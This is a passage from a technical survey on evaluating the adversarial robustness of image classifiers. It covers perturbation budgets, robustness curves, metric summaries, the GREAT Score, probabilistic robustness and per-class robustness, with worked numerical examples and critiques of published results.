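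The budget should also be too small to turn one class into another. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) discusses an early and very cautious version of this idea: a change smaller than the precision of the pixels, 1/255 for ordinary images, should leave the class intact. The paper's own yardstick is the average change needed to turn a training image into one of the opposite class. Risse and colleagues instead looked for the closest pair of images with different labels. These are their ℓ∞ results for subsets of four datasets, with the last two columns calculated from them:

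| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | In steps of 1/255 | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 224 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 92 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 69 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 18 | 9 |

Half the distance matters because a classifier can't give the image midway between two others both of their labels. If two traffic signs with different labels are 18 steps apart, the midway image is within 9 steps of each, so no classifier can be robust on both signs at a budget of 9/255. The usual 8/255 is just below that. One such pair barely lowers a model's accuracy, but the table shows that the same ε can be small for one dataset and near the limit for another.

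### Budgets that are too small or too large

At a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so at a very small budget a robust model scores about the same as a fragile one with the same clean accuracy. At a very large budget every model fails, so their scores are again similar.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) chooses budgets separately for its robust models so that the attack success rate is not close to zero or 100%. It attacks two of these models at ℓ1 budgets of 4 and 12, and standard models on CIFAR at 2 and 4. The paper interprets the extra budgets only within each model and never pools them. Separate budgets work well for studying attacks, but ranking models requires giving them all the same budgets.

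A worse problem with a large budget is that the attack may change the true label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so the attack must have been too weak. Smaller budgets can also change an image's content. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled attacked at 16/255, then a common budget for that dataset. The attack removed the kerb beside the sled and added faint images to the white background.

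Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the usual MNIST budget directly. For an input x, they define the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change after which people would give x a different valid label

To look for changes that make people see a different digit, they took an image of a digit, found the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They made 100 images this way for each distance, and also tried making the changes by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit, so an image that people could no longer label didn't count.

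| ℓ∞ budget | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both budgets are far below 0.88, the distance between the closest MNIST images of different classes. MNIST contains only a tiny fraction of possible digit images, so this distance can rule out a budget as too large but cannot show that a smaller one is safe.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On their altered images within that budget, the model's predictions matched people's labels for 60% of the automatically generated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid, but the predictions should have changed on these images.

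Since ε*(x) varies across inputs, any single budget is a compromise. A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the problem at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that the leading MeanSparse defence later built on, which had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of a different class, and most of the human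 labellers made the same mistake as the model.

Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy is 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%. This correction is rough because only three colleagues judged the images, and nobody checked the attacked images that the model classified correctly. Removing an image also assumes that no other change within the budget could fool the model while leaving the label clear. Still, it may be unfair to count more than a quarter of the model's apparent failures at the standard budget. This matters more for the best models, which have fewer ordinary failures.

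### Robustness curves

An evaluator can avoid relying on one budget by reporting many. Let d(x) be the *minimum adversarial distance* of input x, the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already gets the clean input wrong, d(x) = 0. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the *robustness curve* as

R(ε) = the share of inputs for which the model misclassifies some input within distance ε

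An input x has an adversarial example within budget ε exactly when its minimum adversarial distance, d(x), is at most ε. So R(ε) is the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε, which is the *cumulative distribution function* of the minimum adversarial distances. Many papers instead plot robust accuracy at budget ε, which is 1 − R(ε).

The curve R(ε) starts at the model's clean error rate and cannot fall as ε grows. If a table shows robust accuracy rising with the budget, at least one of the attacks failed to find an adversarial example that exists within its budget. Attacks can only overestimate d(x), so a measured R(ε) is on or below the true curve.

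Göpfert and colleagues also define a *margin curve*, which counts any change of prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It starts at zero rather than at the clean error rate, so a plot needs a label identifying which of the two curves it shows.

Each definition of distance has its own curve. For a linear classifier, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ only stretches or squeezes the curve, but for other classifiers it can also change the curve's shape. In one example, every point lies at ℓ2 distance 1 from a curved decision boundary. The ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb gradually.

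### When the curves cross

Risse and colleagues compared small image classifiers with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained in five ways:

- standard training;
- adversarial training;
- a robust loss, which comes from work on provable defences;
- margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training data, combined with adversarial training;
- a universal version of margin regularisation, which does this for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once.

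Their six datasets were the four in the table above, Tiny ImageNet and a set of smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity. They used PGD to estimate the ℓ∞ curves. Here are the CIFAR-10 results at three budgets, converted from error rates to robust accuracy:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard | Adversarial | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial | Universal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
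| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255 but the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, where it is 19 points behind the robust loss. Results at only one of these budgets could therefore support either method, depending on the budget. The ranking can also depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation. A margin-regularised model trained against ℓ2 perturbations beat the universal one at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but did worse than it at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are typical of the literature.

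These networks are small and far less robust than today's most robust models, and Risse and colleagues used only one attack for each distance. The experiment shows that crossings happen between real models, but it doesn't show how common they are near the top of a leaderboard.

Adding a few more budgets helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and the other wins at every budget on the second. In practice, though, the scores at tested budgets limit the possible scores between them, because accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. At 6/255, the adversarially trained model must score between 8% and 32% under the same attack, and the robust-loss model between 27% and 43%. Where such ranges overlap,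 the evaluator can test another budget between those already tested.

A curve can also show when a model has adapted to its training budget, which a test at exactly that budget would miss. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy drops sharply just beyond 0.3. Risse and colleagues saw the slope change near the training budget on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the tested distance.

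They recommend robustness curves as the standard way to compare models, and want researchers to use the dataset to justify any particular budget. The main obstacle is that estimating a minimum distance for every input takes a lot of computation.

### Summarising a curve in one number

Suppose an attack finds these distances for two models on the same five inputs, all of which both models classify correctly when clean:

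- **Model A:** 1, 1, 1, 9, 9
- **Model B:** 3, 3, 3, 3, 3

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 40% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 5 | 40% | 0% | A |
| Median distance | 1 | 3 | B |
| Mean distance | 4.2 | 3 | A |
| Area under the robust accuracy curve, up to ε = 4 | 2.2 | 3 | B |
| Area under the robust accuracy curve, up to ε = 10 | 4.2 | 3 | A |

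The curves cross at a budget of 3. B is better from 1 up to 3, and A is better from 3 up to 9. The summaries in the table are all correct, but they disagree because they weight the budgets differently.

*Robust accuracy at one ε* is the easiest metric to interpret and the right choice when there is a good reason for that ε. It doesn't distinguish an input that is misclassified just above the budget from one that would need a perturbation ten times larger.

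*The median* is the budget at which the attack has broken half of the inputs. It doesn't need a chosen ε, and a few extreme distances have little effect on it. But it doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs break. For example, B would still have a median of 3 if two of its distances fell to 0.1. *RoBIC* (2021) criticises other benchmarks for setting budgets arbitrarily and uses a summary called "half-distortion" that doesn't need a budget. Such measures still involve a choice, which for the median is to look at the halfway point.

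*The mean* uses every distance, but large ones can dominate it. If A's two distances of 9 became 90, its mean would rise from 4.2 to 36.6, even though an attacker limited to a budget of 5 would succeed on the same examples as before.

*The area under the curve* up to a limit L equals the mean of the distances after every distance above L is lowered to L, because each input counts as correct until the budget reaches its distance. With L = 4, A's distances become 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, and their mean is 2.2. With L at 9 or more, no distance is lowered and the area is the ordinary mean. B has the larger area for limits between 1 and 6, and A for any limit above 6. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* reports the area up to two limits, 16 and 30, on the grounds that changes become visible beyond the first and the class unrecognisable beyond the second. That is a sensible way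 to choose L, but L then needs justifying just as a single budget does.

### Averaging reciprocals

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses a different summary for *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict readable attributes of an image, such as "has curved beak", and then choose a class from those attributes. The distance d is the smallest ℓ2 change to the attribute values that changes the class. The *attackability score* of an input is

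attackability = 1 / (d + 10⁻⁸)

and the model's score is the mean over the dataset. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Higher scores mean easier attacks.

For the two models above, the mean attackability is 0.64 for A and 0.33 for B, so B looks more robust, even though A has the larger mean distance. Averaging reciprocals gives most of the weight to small distances, which may be reasonable if the weakest inputs matter most.

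A single input on the decision boundary can dominate the mean attackability. If one of B's five distances falls from 3 to 0, that input's attackability becomes 100 million and the mean rises from 0.33 to about 20 million. Robust accuracy at ε = 2 falls only from 100% to 80%, and the median attackability stays at 0.33. Even among 10,000 inputs, one such case would raise the mean to about 10,000. These huge values come from the constant rather than the model, since replacing 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁴ would reduce the five-input mean from 20 million to about 2,000. An input very close to the boundary also inflates the mean, but less, since a distance of 0.001 gives an attackability of about 1,000.

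Sridhar also proposes reporting the median and the 95th percentile, which are much safer. Because taking a reciprocal reverses the order, the 95th percentile of attackability corresponds to the 5th percentile of distance, which is useful for describing the weakest inputs.

A second difficulty is that readers could mistake the "relative perturbation norm" in the published results for the ordinary average distance. Wherever the rounding allows a check, this norm is the reciprocal of the mean attackability listed beside it. For example, a baseline not trained for stability has a mean attackability of 2.196 and a norm of 0.46. Since attackability is the reciprocal of distance, the norm is the *harmonic mean* of the distances, which is dominated by the small ones.

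With stronger regularisation, this norm rises to 4,249.58 and eventually to more than 49 million. The model has 312 attributes, each between 0 and 1, so two valid sets of values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A change of 4,249.58 is therefore impossible, and it would be more accurate to report that the attack found no valid change. Accuracy at that setting was also 10.6 points below the baseline.

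### How to measure the distances and record failures

The attack determines what kind of data the evaluator gets. Cinà and colleagues class PGD and APGD as *fixed-budget attacks*. They class methods such as FAB, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, as *minimum-norm attacks*.

The minimum-norm problem is harder because "the model makes an error" is either true or false and provides no gradient to follow. But one run gives a distance for every input on which the attack succeeds. The evaluator can draw the whole curve from those distances, whereas a fixed-budget run gives one point on it.

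The size of a fixed-budget attack's perturbation is a poor estimate of the minimum distance, because the attack is not designed to minimize the perturbation. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the largest perturbation was exactly 8/255 for every model and dataset, and the averages were just below that, so they mostly reflect the budget.

To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues repeat it at different budgets. For ℓ∞ they start at 1/255 and double the budget after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget where the attack fails and one where it succeeds. Then they repeatedly test the midpoint between the two, narrowing the range each time. If the attack can break an image from 5/255 upwards, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375 (in units of 1/255), and reports 5/255. These ten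 attempts share one query allowance, so each is weaker than a full attack at one budget. Even so, targeted APGD came first in AttackBench's ℓ∞ ranking using this search. When computing power is limited, it is reasonable to run a full-strength attack at the main budget and a search that takes less compute for the rest of the curve.

An attack that fails at a budget of 8 gives no distance, only the information that this search found nothing up to 8. Statisticians call such a result *censored*. Suppose the search on model A stops at 8 and therefore fails on the two inputs at 9:

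| Treatment of the two failures | Mean distance | Robust accuracy at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1 | 0% |
| Record them as 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Record them as 8 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Record them as infinite | infinite | 40% |

Leaving out failed attacks removes from the average the inputs on which the model did best. This mistake is easy to make because many attack programs return distances only for successes. Sridhar's paper, for instance, defines its average perturbation norm over successful perturbations. The averages for two models can then cover different inputs, and a defence that stops all but the easiest attacks may appear to have become weaker.

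Recording a failure as a distance of 8 gives the correct area under the measured curve up to 8, but this area is not the mean distance, so its label should include the limit. Recording the failure as infinite gives the correct measured curve at every budget up to 8 and leaves the median at 1. If the attack fails on more than half of the inputs, the evaluator can report the median only as "above 8".

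An input that the model misclassifies before the attack has a distance of 0 in a robustness curve, and it must not be recorded as infinity if the attack fails. The record for each input should therefore include whether the clean prediction was correct, the smallest successful change, and the largest budget searched.

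## Whole-model scores from confidence margins and random perturbations

Two kinds of whole-model score avoid the slow search for the smallest change to each input that makes the model wrong. The GREAT Score uses the model's confidence on unattacked images to estimate the average size of that change. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model's answer stays correct after a random change, rather than the worst possible one.

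### How the GREAT Score works

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, wanted a lower bound on the mean minimum ℓ2 distance over all the images a model might meet, not only those in a test set. An image generator stands in for that wider population. The steps are:

1. Pick a class at random and generate an image of that class from random Gaussian noise.
2. Pass the image through the classifier once and read its confidence in each class, a number from 0 to 1.
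3. Subtract the highest confidence in a wrong class from the confidence in the right class. This is the *margin*. If it is negative, the model is wrong, and the margin counts as 0.
4. Multiply the margin by √(π/2), about 1.253.
5. Repeat for many images (Li and colleagues used 500) and take the average.

Suppose a model gives the right class and the most likely wrong class confidences of 0.90 and 0.06 on one image, 0.55 and 0.35 on a second, and 0.30 and 0.60 on a third. The margins are 0.84, 0.20 and 0. Multiplying them by 1.253 gives image scores of 1.05, 0.25 and 0, and the average of these, the GREAT Score, is 0.43. According to the theorem behind the method, an attacker would need to change these images by an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.43 on average. No model can score above 1.253, because no margin exceeds 1.

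The method is much faster than AutoAttack. For one large CIFAR-10 model, it took 0.038 seconds per image, against 60.9 seconds for AutoAttack, so 500 images would take 19 seconds instead of almost eight and a half hours. The listed times for all 17 CIFAR-10 models imply speed-ups of about 450 to 1,800 times.

It also requires only the model's confidences, so an outsider can apply it to an online service. Li and colleagues used generated faces to score six commercial and open-source tools that classify faces by gender. All six scored lower on faces with glasses, and BetaFace's score fell from 0.973 to 0.547. They checked the result for DeepFace, another of the six, with Square Attack, and DeepFace's robust accuracy was also lower with glasses (65.8%) than without (89.0%).

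### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The factor √(π/2) comes from a limit on how quickly a margin can shrink. If the margin falls by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, an attacker must move the image by at least margin / L before another class can score as high. For an ordinary neural network, L can be very large and is hard to compute.

Li and colleagues avoid computing it by using a known result about averages. Suppose a function has values between 0 and 1, and its value at each point is replaced with its average over Gaussian noise (of standard deviation 1) added to that point. The new function changes by at most √(2/π), about 0.80, per unit of distance. Dividing the margin by √(2/π) is the same as multiplying it by √(π/2).

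This result covers only the averaged function. A classifier that averaged its confidences over many noisy copies of each image would have the guarantee, and randomized smoothing relies on a similar idea. But the GREAT Score uses the ordinary classifier's confidence on each image without added noise. The only Gaussian noise in the method is the generator's input, so the average in the proof runs over different generated images. The result therefore limits how fast the average margin changes as the generator's input shifts. The proof then applies the same limit to changes in the pixels, which the result does not justify.

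For the deployed classifier, the score is a valid lower bound if the margin never changes by more than 0.80 per unit of distance. The method does not check this condition.

### What the temperature does to the guarantee

Classifiers usually turn logits into confidences with a *softmax*, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Dividing all the logits by a positive number T, the *temperature*, makes the confidences more extreme when T is below 1 and more even when T is above 1. This rescaling doesn't change any predictions, so every minimum adversarial distance stays the same, but the GREAT Score changes.

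Suppose a toy classifier has a single input x and two classes with logits x and −x. The decision boundary is at x = 0, so an input at x = 0.1 has a minimum distance of exactly 0.1.

| Temperature | Margin | Score | Valid lower bound on 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.063 | yes |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.955 | no |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.253 | no |

For this classifier, the bound holds at every input only if the temperature is at least 1.253. Other classifiers have other thresholds, and finding the threshold for a real network requires working out how fast its margin can change. A developer could also inflate a model's score by lowering the temperature. At a low enough temperature, any model scores about 1.253 times its clean accuracy, so an undefended model with 95% clean accuracy would score 1.19 without becoming any harder to attack.

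Li and colleagues adjust the temperature deliberately, to make the scores of different models more comparable. They run the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, on generated images and choose the temperature at which the ranking by GREAT Score best matches the ranking by the distances found. They call this *calibration*. These are four of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, under their RobustBench labels:

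| Model | Robust accuracy on RobustBench (ℓ2, 0.5) | Uncalibrated score | Calibrated score | Mean distance found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32% | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Gowal2020 | 74.50% | 0.124 | 1.116 | 1.253 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.569 | 1.199 | 1.285 |
| Ding2020MMA | 66.09% | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

For all 17 models, both scores are below the mean distance that the attack found. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation of the lower bound, but it is weak evidence, because the attack's distances are only upper bounds on the true distances.

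They also describe each image's score as a certified distance for that image, but their own results contradict this after calibration. No image can score above 1.253, so Rebuffi_extra can average 1.216 only if at most 5% of its images score 0.5 or less. If the scores were certified distances, the other 95% or more would be provably safe at a budget of 0.5. Yet at that budget, the model misclassified 12.8% of the generated images under AutoAttack. If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least 7% have a score larger than their true minimum distance. The claim about the average could still be true, but the calibrated scores give no guarantee for single images.

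### Agreement with rankings by attack

A score without a guarantee can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.662 with RobustBench's ranking before calibration and 0.897 after it.

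The uncalibrated score badly misranks some models. Augustin2020 has the second-highest score of the 17 models but ranks thirteenth on RobustBench, while Gowal2020 has the second-lowest score but ranks tenth. Confidence depends heavily on how a model was trained, and a model with low confidence can still be hard to attack.

The calibrated figure of 0.897 is probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues tuned the temperature on the same 17 models that they then ranked. They also tried four ways of turning logits into confidences. With the best temperature for each, the correlations were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and they kept the method that gave 0.90. Under an ordinary softmax, the more robust models tended to score lower. The calibrated scores are also close together, with eight models between 1.200 and 1.216. A fairer test would choose the temperature on some models and rank others.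 It would also show whether the method still saves time on new models, because attacking each one to recalibrate would use up much of the time saved.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), which also splits the score by class, proposes calibrating without an attack. It chooses the temperature at which the scores best match the models' clean accuracies, and reports a correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench. But the calibrated scores it lists for the 17 models give a correlation of only about 0.52, whereas its uncalibrated scores reproduce the reported 0.662. The 0.871 therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. A more basic problem is that tuning a score to match clean accuracy can turn it into a measure of clean accuracy.

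The GREAT Score may not be able to match RobustBench's ranking perfectly. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their generated images, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench's. The GREAT Score also estimates a mean distance, which can rank models differently from robust accuracy at a single budget.

### Probabilistic robustness

Cameras and microphones add noise to their recordings without trying to cause an error. For such cases it is more useful to know how often a change causes an error than whether any harmful change exists. The *probabilistic robustness* (PR) of an input x with true class y is

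PR(x) = the probability that the model assigns x + δ to class y, when δ is a random change from a stated distribution

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced probabilistic robustness (PR) through its opposite, the probability of an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets PR as a long-run frequency, the share of correct answers in an endless series of independent random changes to the input. PR must be defined for a particular distribution of these changes, just as an attack must be defined for a particular ε. A PR of 99% means little without that distribution, which might be, for example, uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 for each input value.

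Two common summaries of PR for a whole model are the mean over inputs and *probabilistic accuracy*, the share of inputs whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the risk of error that the evaluator will accept for each input. Suppose model A has a PR of 99% on every input, while model B has 100% on 98 of every 100 inputs and 50% on the other two. Both have a mean of 99%. With ρ = 1%, probabilistic accuracy is 100% for A and 98% for B. With ρ = 0.5%, it is 0% for A and still 98% for B.

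To estimate PR, an evaluator draws many random changes and counts the correct answers. This takes a lot of computation when errors are rare. If 1,000 draws produce no error, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. Webb and colleagues point out that finding no error gives a statistical estimate of safety, not a proof.

They use *multilevel splitting* for rare errors. It breaks one rare event into several more common ones:

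1. Draw random changes and record for each one how far the correct class's logit is ahead of the best rival's. An error occurs when this lead falls to zero.
2. Find a lead that only the worst 10% of the draws fall below.
3. Starting from those draws, generate new random changes that also stay below that lead, in proportion to their original probability.
4. Find the lead that the worst 10% of the new draws fall below, and repeat until the lead reaches zero.
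5. Multiply the proportions. Six steps of 10% give an error rate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

With 1,000 draws per step, this method takes thousands of draws in total, whereas simple counting would need millions to see even a few errors. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes using the method to estimate how often self-driving software fails.

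When the noise has a known form, a proof can replace sampling. *PROVEN* (2018) adapts worst-case certificates to allow a small, stated risk of error, which makes the certified distances much larger.

### How PR compares with accuracy under attack

Random perturbations are much weaker than adversarial ones because their effects mostly cancel out. For example, if a linear classifier gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can move every value in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. Uniform noise of the same maximum size moves about half of them the other way. The attacker's change shifts the score by √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the shift from random noise.

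*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of robustness in 229 models across seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. Each model was tested with four attacks and with several types and sizes of random noise. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for one architecture under uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) and 0.12 (about 31/255). The columns headed "all images" were calculated by multiplying the scores by clean accuracy.

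| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.03, all images | PR at 0.12 | PR at 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR, adversarial training aimed at PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 95.46% | 82.4% |

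The model with standard training correctly classifies 97.64% of randomly changed versions of images it originally gets right, but it gets none right under AutoAttack. High PR is therefore no evidence of resistance to attack. There is some evidence that models that resist attack have high PR, because every adversarially trained model in this comparison had a PR above 99% at 0.03. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves PR "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at PR.

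That conclusion depends on the denominator. They calculate PR only over images the model classifies correctly when clean, but they calculate accuracy under attack over all images. They leave misclassified images out of PR because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense, and they corrected earlier code that had included such images. But, as with attack success rate, leaving those images out hides the effect of lower clean accuracy. If clean errors count as failures, the model trained with uniform noise is right 93.3% of the time at 0.03, and the PGD-trained model 83.5%. The order reverses at 0.12. A model trained with Gaussian noise does well at both levels, with 92.8% at 0.03 and 79.6% at 0.12. For someone who expects only light noise and no attacker, training with noise looks like the better choice.

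The benchmark also includes a possible case of gradient masking. A model trained with CVaR, a method that focuses on the most harmful of several random changes, had 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

Evaluators seldom know the exact distribution of the disturbances a model will meet. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose *non-parametric probabilistic robustness* (NPPR), the lowest probabilistic robustness (PR) that any distribution in a permitted set produces.

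NPPR can't be higher than the PR for any one distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than robust accuracy at the same budget. If the set contains every possible distribution, it includes one that always chooses the adversarial example, so NPPR equals robust accuracy. The choice of set therefore determines where NPPR falls between PR and robust accuracy.

To search for a bad distribution, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to control a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. The network learns to produce random changes that reduce the correct class's lead, and a final step keeps every change within the budget. It can use the image, its true class, both or neither. These are results for one CIFAR-10 model, again over images that it classifies correctly when clean:

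| Measure | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR, uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| NPPR, neither image nor class | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| NPPR, class only | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| NPPR, image only | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| NPPR, image and class | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

Changing the noise distribution alone lowers PR at 16/255 from 97% to 65%, so an evaluator who assumes uniform noise could greatly underestimate the risk.

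However, the estimates are less conservative than the definition. A network that takes the image as input could ignore it, so the true minimum with the image can't be higher than the minimum without it. The estimates in the table are higher with the image (84.17% against 73.25% at 16/255), so the search missed a worse distribution. Like an attack, the estimator gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. Reporting the lowest value from all four versions would be safer than reporting the image-and-class version, which Wang and colleagues use for their main comparison.

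### One input under each score

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly with the confidences from the first example, 0.90 and 0.06. It also correctly classifies 99.9% of copies of the image with uniform random changes within 8/255, but an adversarial example exists within the same limit, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 from the image.

| Score | Result for this image | Where it is apt |
|---|---|---|
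| Worst-case robustness | Not robust | An attacker who can search for a harmful change |
| PR | 99.9% | Random disturbances with a known distribution |
| Probabilistic accuracy | Passes at ρ = 1%, fails at ρ = 0.01% | The same, with a limit on the risk for each input |
| NPPR | Between 0% and 99.9%, depending on the permitted set | Random disturbances whose distribution is unknown |
| GREAT Score | 1.05 | Quick screening for ℓ2 attacks, before a proper test |

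The GREAT Score is more than twice the true distance of 0.4, and one couldn't detect the error from its calculation. The score may help to decide which models or groups of images to attack first, but it can't replace the attack.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong because real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. This is a good argument when the disturbance is sensor noise, though even then 99.9% robustness may not be enough. At that rate, a model processing 30 camera pictures a second, each with fresh noise, would make an error about every 33 seconds. If the lens were scratched, the same error could recur in every picture. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, treats the step from a model's probabilistic robustness to a safety claim about the whole system as a separate problem.

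The argument fails when someone chooses the input. An attacker who guesses at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries. A service that blocks users after five tries cuts that chance to 0.5%, but an attacker who can search for the adversarial example on a copy of the model needs only one try.

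## Measuring robustness for each class

Every score so far describes a whole model. The same attack results can also show which classes are easy to break. Within one model, the robust accuracies of two classes can differ by 50 percentage points.

### Robust accuracy for one class

The robust accuracy of class k is the usual ratio, R / N, computed over only the test inputs whose true class is k.

In the ten-image record, with attacks A and B combined, the model's robust accuracy is 1/4 for cats, 1/3 for dogs and 2/3 for ships. The overall figure is the average of these values, weighted by each class's share of the test set:

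4/10 × 1/4 + 3/10 × 1/3 + 3/10 × 2/3 = 4/10

The unweighted average is slightly higher, at 41.7%. The two averages are equal when every class has the same number of test inputs, as in CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 per class.

Because of the weights, the overall figure depends on the mix of classes as well as on the model. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, report a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats under 20 steps of PGD. On test sets containing only those two classes, it would score as follows:

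| Ships | Cats | Overall robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 66.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 26.3% |

An attacker who can choose the class will attack only cats, which reduces robust accuracy to 21.2%. This minimum over the classes is the *worst-class robust accuracy*. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) includes the choice of class in the threat model and gives the example of a street-sign recogniser that is 99% accurate on average but never recognises a stop sign.

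The lowest per-class robust accuracy is the right figure when the attacker can choose which class to attack, as a vandal can choose which road sign to alter. Someone who wants a malicious program to pass as harmless must attack the malicious class, so the relevant figure is that class's robust accuracy, even if another class scores lower.

Measured worst-class accuracy, like measured overall accuracy, is an upper bound on the true value. The measured *class gap*, which is the best class's score minus the worst class's, can be larger or smaller than the true gap, because a stronger attack could lower either score by more.

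### Pushed out of a class or into it

Low robust accuracy for a class means an attacker can easily make the model misclassify inputs from that class. It doesn't measure how easily an attacker can make the model assign other inputs to that class, which matters more when the attacker wants a particular output. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) treats these as two kinds of fairness, source-class and target-class, and tries to balance both during training.

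A *confusion matrix under attack* contains the information for both. Each row is a true class, and each column is the class that the model predicts for the attacked image. Here is an invented one with 100 images per class:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted deer | Predicted ship | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| Deer | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% |
| Ship | 20 | 5 | 75 | 75% |

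The rows show that deer are the easiest to push out of their class, since only 30 of 100 keep the right label. The columns show that most errors end up as "cat": 60 deer and 20 ships, or 80 of the 145 errors. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, turn the column into a metric, the *Class False Positive Score* (CFPS):

CFPS of class k = inputs from other classes that the model labels k / all misclassified inputs

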